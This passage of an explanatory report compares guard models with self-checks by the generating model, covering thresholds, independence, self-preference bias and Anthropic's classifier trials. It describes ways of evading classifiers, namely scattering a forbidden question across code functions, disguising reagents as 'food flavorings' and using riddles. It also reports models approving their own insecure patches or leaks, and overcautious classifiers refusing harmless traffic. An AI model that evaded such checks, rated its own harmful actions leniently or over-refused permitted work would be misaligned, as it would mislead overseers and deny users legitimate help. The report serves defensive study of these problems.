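# Using a separate model to check what a language model generates: independence, cost and classifier temperature

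## What a safety check on generated text does

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the result is fit to show a user. Companies that use these models in products therefore often add a safety check, a program that reads the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and decides whether the exchange may go ahead. In this report, the generator is the model that writes the answer, and the validator is whatever judges it. The validator may be a separate model, the generator itself answering a further question, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal state. A guard model is a separate language model trained specifically to do this check.

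For example, a customer might ask the assistant on a cleaning-products shop's website what will remove limescale from a shower screen. A first check finds nothing wrong with the question. The generator then drafts an answer recommending a descaler from the shop's range, with advice to rinse well and open a window. The validator passes the draft, and the customer gets the answer. If the draft also says that a splash of bleach will speed things up, the validator should block it, because bleach and an acidic descaler together give off a toxic gas. The shop's software then shows a stock apology or has the generator try again.

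*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, calls the two checks the input guard and the output guard. The input guard is meant to catch attempts to trick the generator or extract personal data, and blocking a request at that point avoids generating an answer. The output guard is meant to catch cases like the bleach example. Some products have only one guard, and a single guard model can also judge the prompt and response in one call.

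### Three places to check

A check on the prompt alone can stop a customer who asks outright how to make a toxic gas, but it cannot stop the bleach advice, which the model has not yet written when the check runs. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft measured how often harmless prompts lead to harmful answers. They had annotators write prompts on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at several levels of severity, and sent them to GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with content filtering off. People then labelled the prompt and the answer separately in all 1,250 pairs, and found 141 answers harmful to some degree. An operator who reviewed only the answers to harmful prompts would have caught 109 of these and missed 32. A better prompt classifier would not have helped, because people, not a classifier, had judged those 32 prompts harmless. Of the 32 missed answers,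 29 were at the lowest level of harm and none at the highest. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover the categories, so these proportions do not carry over to ordinary traffic.

In the same data, prompt checks also err in the other direction. Only 12.8% of the harmful prompts led to a harmful answer; in the other cases the model refused or wrote something safe. An operator who blocks on the prompt turns all of those users away. Some operators will want that, but they are judging the request and learn little about the answer.

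A user can also hide the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Attackers scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put the pieces together and answer. The prompt classifier had only the fragments to judge, and each was harmless on its own.

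A check on the response alone receives exactly what the customer would read, but not the question. Suppose the customer asks whether bleach and descaler can go into the same bucket, and the generator answers, "Yes, equal parts, and leave it for ten minutes." Nothing in that answer is harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers deliberately exploited this gap by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" or wrap its instructions in a riddle. Some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, can be read without the prompt, but others make sense only to someone who knows what the user asked.

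The remaining option is to judge the prompt and response together, with what Anthropic's researchers call an exchange classifier. Theirs assesses the prompt first, then reads the response alongside it in small batches of tokens as the generator produces them. To compare it with the older pair of classifiers, they invited people to attack both systems and counted the attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. A lower rate is what one would expect, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four successes, which is close to the two observed. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this difference is unimportant.

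A classifier that judges the prompt and response together may condemn a harmless response because the prompt is alarming. For example, if the customer asks how to poison a neighbour's dog and the generator refuses, the classifier may label the refusal unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, call this prompt leakage and trace it to training. Most guard models learn to predict one label from the whole conversation, so they can rely on any feature that tends to go with the label, including features of the prompt. Asking for separate verdicts on the prompt and the response at least makes the problem visible. In the sample code for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user asks how to steal money, the assistant declines, and the expected output is "unsafe" for the user and "safe" for the response. The opposite combination, a safe prompt with an unsafe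 response, was so scarce in NVIDIA's human-labelled data that the company generated extra examples by machine.

### How a language model gives a verdict

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers turn it into a classifier by arranging the input so that the next token is the verdict.

Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built at Meta from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, set the pattern for these checks. Its input has four parts: a policy, written as numbered categories with a plain description of what each forbids and allows; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation itself; and a description of the output format. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token, and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.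 Because the verdict is the first token, an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" at that position as a score. To switch from checking prompts to checking responses, the operator changes only the wording of the instruction.

Putting the policy in the input means that an operator can change it without training a new model. The training encouraged this. In some examples the researchers deleted from the policy every category that a text violated and changed its label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge by the categories in front of it. For the shop this matters a good deal. Llama Guard's six standard categories run from violence and hate to self-harm, and none of them covers accidents with household chemicals, so the shop would have to write its own. How well a rewritten policy works is an empirical question. On a test set built around OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard scored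 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input, and 0.872 once the researchers added descriptions and a few examples. (The measure summarises performance over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.)

Guard models in 2026 keep the design and vary the wording. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a 3-billion-parameter guard model from the French company Mistral AI that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question. The shop might ask: "Does this answer recommend mixing products that are dangerous together?" The text to judge can be a prompt, a response or a pair. The model then produces a raw number, or logit, for each possible next token, and the system keeps two of them, *y* for "yes" and *n* for "no". The score is

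s = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1.2 and *n* is 2.0, the score is about 0.31.

The system's designers decide how to turn these two probabilities into a verdict, and different methods can give different verdicts from the same probabilities. One method is to let the model generate its verdict like any other text. If the system draws the token at random according to the probabilities, the bleach answer gets a "yes" about 31 times in 100 and a "no" otherwise. If it always takes the more probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the verdict is "no". A setting called temperature moves a system between these behaviours by flattening or sharpening the probabilities. The other method is to generate nothing and compare the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the shop allows the answer, as it would with greedy decoding, because the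 more probable of two options is always above one half. At 0.3 the shop blocks it.

Not every guard model's ordinary output lets an operator choose a threshold. Of the eleven models that Calvi and colleagues list, three return a score and eight return a label. Two of those eight give written reasoning before the label. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), part of the Qwen family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, grades its verdicts by risk level. One of its labels is "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe, so the operator can in effect choose between two thresholds.

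### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A validator can pass harmful text, which is a miss, or block harmless text, which is a false positive. It blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold, so the choice of threshold determines how many of each error it makes. Suppose the shop's assistant has written 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and the validator has scored them all. The counts below are invented for illustration.

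| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed (misses) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47 | 3 | 76 | 874 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 7 | 19 | 931 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 18 | 2 | 948 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks dangerous advice to four more customers, but also blocks good answers to 57 others. Raising it to 0.8 nearly eliminates false positives but lets through more than a third of the harmful answers. To reduce both errors at once, the shop needs a validator whose scores separate harmful from harmless text better. Artificial Analysis advises operators to favour whichever error is less serious for their product, so a clinical tool would accept more false positives and a consumer chat service would accept more missed harmful answers.

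A threshold of 0.5 is not special, and it can produce very different results in different validators. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service at 0.5. Their flags were correct about equally often, 88% and 87% of the time, but Llama Guard caught 86% of the harmful texts and OpenAI's service caught 25%. Some of that gap exists because the test's labels followed Meta's policy, and some of it would presumably close if OpenAI's service ran at a lower threshold. Anthropic's researchers instead decided how many refusals they could tolerate, 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chats called WildChat, and set the threshold to produce that rate.

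Such a low figure makes sense because harmful text may be rare. In the table, one answer in twenty is harmful. If only one in a thousand were, the same validator at 0.5 would, over 100,000 answers, block 86 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. A test set made up mostly of harmful prompts can hide this problem. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports on a guard model tested with prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The model wrongly blocked 9.05% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.30% of the harmful ones, yet 99% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. These figures imply that harmful prompts outnumbered harmless ones by about ten to one, roughly the reverse of what most products would receive.

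### Accuracy, independence and repeatability

Calling a validator reliable can mean that it is accurate, independent of the generator, or repeatable. Accuracy is how often its verdicts are right. A validator is independent if it misses the generator's harmful answers no more often than it misses comparable harmful text from elsewhere. It is repeatable if it gives the same text the same verdict every time, whether or not the verdict is right.

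A validator can be accurate, make errors independent of the generator's, or give consistent verdicts, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. A second copy of the generator, with its verdicts sampled at random, might judge 97 answers in 100 correctly, but pass the answers that the generator got wrong and change its verdict on borderline ones from one run to the next. A coin toss makes errors unrelated to the generator's, but it is right only half the time, and its verdict on the same text can change with each toss. A program that blocks every text under 100 words and passes the rest always gives the same text the same verdict. But if the generator's harmless answers are mostly short and its harmful ones long, the program is wrong most of the time. It also misses the generator's harmful answers more often than equally harmful texts of a sentence or two by other writers.

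Published comparisons of guard models mostly measure accuracy. Artificial Analysis, for instance, gave each model 7,232 prompts and compared the verdicts with human or dataset labels. It did not score responses, so its results cannot show whether a validator misses a particular generator's errors. A separate model is also not necessarily independent of the generator. The exchange classifier that guarded Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a different model from the same family and developer.

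## The case for giving the check to a separate model

People who argue for a separate validator usually give four reasons. A prompt that has misled the generator into writing a harmful answer may mislead it again when it judges that answer. Language models tend to favour text they wrote. Developers can train a separate validator on one narrow policy, and choose its false-positive rate, without changing the generator. They can also update, audit and log the validator separately from the generator.

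"Separate" can mean three different things here, and the four reasons do not all call for the same one. A validator has a separate context if it judges the answer in a new conversation, and not as a further turn of the conversation that produced it. It has separate training if its developers trained it specifically to check text. It has separate weights if they started from a different model. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, changes them somewhat, but a fine-tuned copy of the generator still gets most of what it knows from the generator.)

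| Validator | Separate context | Separate training | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator, asked in the same conversation | No | No | No |
| The generator, asked in a new conversation | Yes | No | No |
| A copy of the generator, fine-tuned as a classifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| A guard model built from another company's model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Judging an answer in the context that produced it

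Suppose a customer wrongly tells a cleaning shop's AI assistant that the shop's descaler contains no acid, and the generator replies that bleach can go into the same bucket. If the shop's software then prompts the generator, in the same conversation, to check whether its answer was safe, the false statement is still in the input. The generator may well classify the answer as safe because it follows from that statement.

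The generator itself can judge the answer in a new conversation that contains only the answer and the shop's policy, which leaves out the false statement. Using a different model does not help by itself, because if that model is given the whole conversation, it is given the false statement too. It may have better information about descalers, but that is a reason to choose a better-informed validator rather than just a separate one. Leaving out the conversation can also make harm harder to detect, since some harmful answers look harmless without the question.

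Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much context affects a model's ratings when its weights stay the same. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions such as fixing software and sending emails. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model produced the action itself and rated it in the same response or one turn later.

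The setting strongly affected the ratings. On software fixes that the researchers could verify with tests, models rating in a new conversation scored a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model rated it in the same response. Ratings of failing fixes rose most, so the check got worse at catching bad fixes, which is what the shop would need it for. The researchers also planted misleading instructions in some of the code, which led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting models reason more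 did not consistently improve the ratings.

In these experiments, starting a new conversation was enough to restore good ratings without changing the model. The bias was also much weaker or absent when a model rated another model's actions, even in a format that presented them as the rater's own. An operator who wants the generator to check itself in the same conversation should therefore test it on answers it has just written, because a stored set of examples from other sources would make the check look better than it is.

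### Do models favour their own text?

A generator that checks its own answer in a new conversation might still judge it too leniently because the text resembles what it would write. Researchers use the term self-preference for a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with one by another model or a person, with neither summary labelled by source. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own. If two models agree about quality and have no bias towards their own work, their two probabilities should add up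 to 1. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a probability of 0.6 against GPT-3.5's, for example, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.4. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of models.

The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its summaries from those of the other models and humans 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning with 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Panickssery and his co-authors took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but did not claim to have proved it.

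This evidence has two problems. Reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the weaker models were mostly choosing by position. The researchers also had no independent rating of each summary, so they couldn't tell whether a model preferred its own summary out of bias or because it was better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with the second problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, because their own answers were right. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered wrongly itself. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they favoured their own wrong answers more strongly. For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*,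 compared the score a judge gives its own response with a "gold" score that stands in for the response's real quality, and counted only the difference as bias.

The questions that matter for a safety check are the ones the generator got wrong. If the generator recommended bleach because it lacked information about the gas, it may well approve the recommendation too. But it would probably approve the same recommendation from any other writer, so the cause would be missing information rather than self-preference.

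Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took questions on which the judge had given the worse of two answers, and recorded the probability that it voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and asked again. Self-preference is what remains after subtraction:

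self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer).

On a set of general instructions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model voted for its own worse answer 37.6% of the time and for other models' worse answers about 33% of the time, so only 4.9 percentage points were self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons, and attribute 10.4% of the measured self-preference to the judge favouring itself. They found no self-preference in their repeat of the 2024 summary experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models'.

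Some self-preference remained after the control, and it tended to be larger in larger models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference was 19 points for the largest Qwen model tested and 23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, though each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. Asking the judge to reason first had seemed to help in the 2025 work on checkable answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found that its effects were inconsistent once they applied the control.

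The models in those experiments were mostly from 2024 or earlier. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a task that removes writing style. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, thirty times. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, left an average self-preference of 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points. The judges also differed a good deal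 from one another, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual models.

Telling the judges who had made a selection did change their scores. They rated selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Based on the figures for individual judges, about two thirds of that gap came from marking down work labelled as another model's. But Khullar and colleagues found that explicitly stating who wrote the work had very little effect on ratings of code and tool use. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a judge has less to go on when rating a list of story ingredients than when rating code. Either way, an operator can avoid the problem without a second model by not telling the validator who wrote the text.

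Choosing a second model does not necessarily remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models grade answers to health questions against lists of criteria. Judges from Google's Gemma family tended to overrate other Gemma models as well as themselves, and one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was smaller on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. A shop concerned about self-preference should therefore choose a validator from another family and write its policy as specific questions ("Does this answer recommend mixing bleach with another product?").

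Self-preference is a weaker argument for a separate model than it seemed in 2024. Most of these experiments also measured which text a model rates higher, and a model that prefers its own prose will not necessarily pass dangerous text. To the extent that the bias is real, though, it is the most direct of the four reasons for using separate weights. A stronger version of the argument would be that models from different developers have different gaps in their knowledge and so miss different things, but that is a claim about correlated errors and needs its own evidence.

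### Training a validator for one policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented validator trained for a single purpose, which was to keep Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, attacks that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Anthropic later replaced the system with its exchange classifier.

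The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language defining harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining the properties of household chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and added harmless questions collected from contractors. They trained the system's input and output classifiers on these examples.

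The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In training, the researchers gave every position in an answer the same label, harmful or harmless, and penalised the classifier at each position for its distance from that label. If *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the scores after successive tokens, the estimate used in the later part of training is

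*p*ₜ = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

It can therefore rise but never fall. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score ends the answer and a later low score cannot restart it.

The first prototype used a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it for prizes of up to $15,000. No single method they tried got the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

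For the second version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless categories and fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They also changed how they chose the thresholds, looking for the pair, one for each classifier, that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. On one set of multi-turn chats, for example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate for harmless requests by no more than half a percentage point. To change those limits, the researchers would only have to move the thresholds, leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it was.

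Anthropic announced the system in February 2025 and reported a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, in which the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant increase. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later described both increases as drawbacks and reduced them in its next system, Constitutional Classifiers++.

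A determined person may still succeed even when few synthetic attacks do. In February 2025 Anthropic opened the second version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, and one of the four used a method that Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had some help that real attackers would lack, including an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough.

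These results support separate training more than separate weights. The prototype started from the same weights as the model it guarded and still withstood the attacks in its trial. Sharma and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers with classifiers made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in one case with 32 examples. Although Haiku is the smaller model, the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests. They also cost less to run. Among models of different sizes trained on the same data, the larger ones did better, so the advantage came from the training and not from Haiku's size.

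In Anthropic's tests, adding a separate classifier stopped more attacks than training the generator to refuse. On a sample of prompts from the first trial, ordinary safety training had lowered the success rate of attacks from about 16% to 14%, while adding the input classifier brought it to 2% and adding both brought it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because many participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers.) In preliminary experiments, further training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new situations. Changing the generator can also alter its behaviour on unrelated requests, so its developers would have to test it again, which they can avoid by fine-tuning a copy instead.

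The training method does not depend on Anthropic's models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, presents two guard models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The developers built both from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and used a constitution of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so that the models would have to learn more than a list of alarming words. In the developers' own tests on seven public collections of prompts, the smaller model blocked 4.3% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones. Its combined score was better than those of open guard models with up to 27 billion parameters. The larger model's main improvement was that it blocked fewer harmless prompts. The developers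 attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the test collections, but outsiders would need to check this.

HaloGuard judges only prompts, so it could not catch unsafe advice about bleach in the answer to an innocent question about limescale. It is a separate model, but it is a Qwen model, so a shop whose generator is also a Qwen model would be using a validator from the same family.

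### Updating and auditing the check

Operators can change a separate check without waiting for a new generator. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives this as a practical reason for using guard models in general, because operators can update, calibrate, monitor and deploy them independently of the assistant. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout its week-long public trial, but says that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger them and revise the classifiers when it finds a weakness.

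Current products show some of these advantages. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a developer guide to the model released in September 2026, describes a biology safety classifier that runs in addition to the cybersecurity one. When Anthropic's safeguards decline a request, the developer's software receives a refusal code with the policy area and can automatically send the request to another model. Developers can therefore count refusals by policy area and investigate a sudden increase. However, the biology classifier was introduced with a new generator, so this case does not show how often Anthropic updates its classifiers separately.

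None of this requires a second model. The shop can send each answer back to its generator in a new conversation, with a written policy and a request for a verdict, and record the policy, the answer and the verdict. It can rewrite the policy without changing the sales assistant's instructions, and an auditor can run old answers through the check again. But if the same model writes and checks, upgrading the generator also changes the validator, and the shop has to test the check and set its threshold again. It can avoid this by keeping the old version as the validator for as long as the supplier offers it. It would then be running two models, though probably closely related ones.

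## The case for letting the generator check its own output

The simplest validator for the cleaning shop is the model it already uses, because the shop then has no second model to choose, host or update. The generator is often the most capable model the shop has. If a customer asks for the answer in Welsh, or in Base64 (a standard way to encode text as letters and digits), a generator that can write the answer can probably read it too. A small guard model trained mostly on English may be unable to.

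Judging an answer can also be easier than writing it. A model drafting advice on limescale has to produce a few hundred tokens in order, and one bad choice early on affects the rest. When it judges the draft, it has the whole text in its input and only has to answer one question, such as whether the advice involves mixing bleach with another product. It may therefore write a dangerous sentence and still classify it correctly when asked.

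Ordinary chat models carry information about harm even without training as guards. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes on several such models to recognise harmful prompts. Over eight test collections, the probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average F1 score of 88.3, against 79.6 for Llama Guard 3 and 88.9 for WildGuard, the best of the guard models. (F1 is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and most of what it flags is harmful.) This supports self-checking only indirectly, because the test covered prompts rather than answers, and a model's written verdict may not reflect what a probe can read from its activations. *False Sense of Security* also presents evidence that such probes learn trigger words and the phrasing of instructions rather than harmfulness.

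### When judging is easier than writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a way to measure how much a model gains by judging its own answers. They call it the generation-verification gap. If *f* is the generator, *g* is the validator and *J*(*f*) is the average quality of the generator's answers, then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*u*)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *u* is the score the validator gives an answer. In the simplest case, *w*(*u*) is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so *f*[*w*(*u*)] stands for the answers the validator keeps. In a self-check, *f* and *g* are the same model.

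Suppose 90 of the shop's 100 draft answers are safe, and the check passes 85 of those and 3 of the unsafe ones. Of the 88 answers that remain, 96.6% are safe, so the gap is 6.6 percentage points. If the check instead passed 90% of each kind, 81 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones would remain, which is still 90% safe, so the gap would be zero. The gap doesn't count safe answers that the check rejects, so the shop would have to count these false positives separately. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which a gap exists whenever picking one of several generated answers gives the right answer more often than generating just one.

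The gap vanishes when a model lacks the relevant fact, because it can neither state the fact nor check an answer against it. Song and colleagues tested this with 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen model in the test answered about 41% of them correctly. Filtering its answers through its own judgement changed that figure by less than one percentage point, and the smaller models gained no more than that.

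Even a check that is easy in principle helps only if the model can do it. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, so Song and colleagues gave the models 288 small puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 2% and gained nothing from checking its solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8%, and about 26% of the solutions it approved were right.

A model can also partly learn a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the training sentences. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. They could do neither with too little training, and most could do both with enough.

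Commercial models showed the same pattern on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When it checked scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Raising the reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve accuracy on either task.

These results seem to conflict with the trivia experiment, perhaps partly because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves. In a self-check, the model has already assigned the wrong answer enough probability to generate it, which should make it harder to reject. The trivia experiment used the models' own answers, so it is closer to the shop's situation, but it used older models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

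Facts that change cause another problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models started giving the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked. If a manufacturer adds acid to a descaler that used to be acid-free, the shop's generator might approve advice based on either formula. Putting the current product sheet in the check's input should make the check rely less on what the model learned in training.

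### Asking in the same conversation

The shop can run a self-check by adding a message after the draft: "Does your answer follow the safety policy?" This takes little extra computation because the service can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. But as the previous section described, models rate their own work too generously when asked this way.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated one cause. He took questions with a wrong answer or a faulty line of working, and put the error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer given was 3. The model then continued, and Tsui recorded whether it arrived at the right answer. He defined the blind spot as

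blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's turn) / P(correct | error in user's message).

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average for 14 open models not specially trained in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the experiment could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

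The models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so they must have had the knowledge to do so. Tsui traced the problem to their training data, in which the typical example contained no words of self-correction such as "wait" or "hold on". Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, and just adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. The experiment measures whether models correct themselves unprompted. An explicit question about safety is a stronger cue, and may remove some of the blind spot.

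However, planted errors are a favourable test. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he moved these into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, in which case moving them could not have helped.

### Asking in a new conversation

A better procedure is to copy the answer into a new conversation, add the policy, and ask for a verdict without saying who wrote the answer. The model is then not told that the answer is its own, so any remaining self-preference must come from the text itself.

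Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tested an early version of self-checking on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used adversarial prompts to get 50 harmful responses from each model and collected 50 harmless ones. Each model then classified its own responses and the other model's as harmful or harmless, given only the response and a request to classify it. The results below are for prompts that put the request after the response.

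| Validator | Generator | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 2% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 38% |

Each model missed about one of its own harmful responses and none of the other's, but a difference of one text in fifty could easily be chance. The choice of validator made a much larger difference to false positives. GPT-3.5 blocked no harmless text from either model, while Llama 2 blocked more than a third of GPT-3.5's harmless responses. The wording of the check also mattered a good deal. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 blocked 42% of its own harmless responses, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet.

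Phute and colleagues concluded that self-examination reduces the success of attacks "to virtually 0", which is more than their experiment can support. They hand-picked some of the harmful responses because they were explicit, and the attacks were designed to get past the generator's refusals, not to deceive the check. The shop's bleach advice, one bad sentence in an otherwise helpful answer, would be harder to catch.

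In a more recent comparison, Khullar and colleagues had both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 judge software fixes written by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 told working fixes from failing ones about 99% of the time, no better than GPT-5 did in a new conversation.

The bugs were reasonably difficult, since the researchers had chosen ones that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed to fix. But both validators were close to perfect, so the test could not have shown much difference between them. Judging whether a fix works also differs from judging whether a text is harmful. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a second model would add nothing in a safety check.

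### Revising after a critique

The generator can also criticise its draft and then write a new one, so the customer can get an improved answer instead of an apology. This is riskier than only asking the model to judge the draft, because it may replace a good answer with a bad one.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this happened often in the models of the time. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options were often loosely related to the question, and asking the model to find problems with its answer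 seems to have pushed it towards them.

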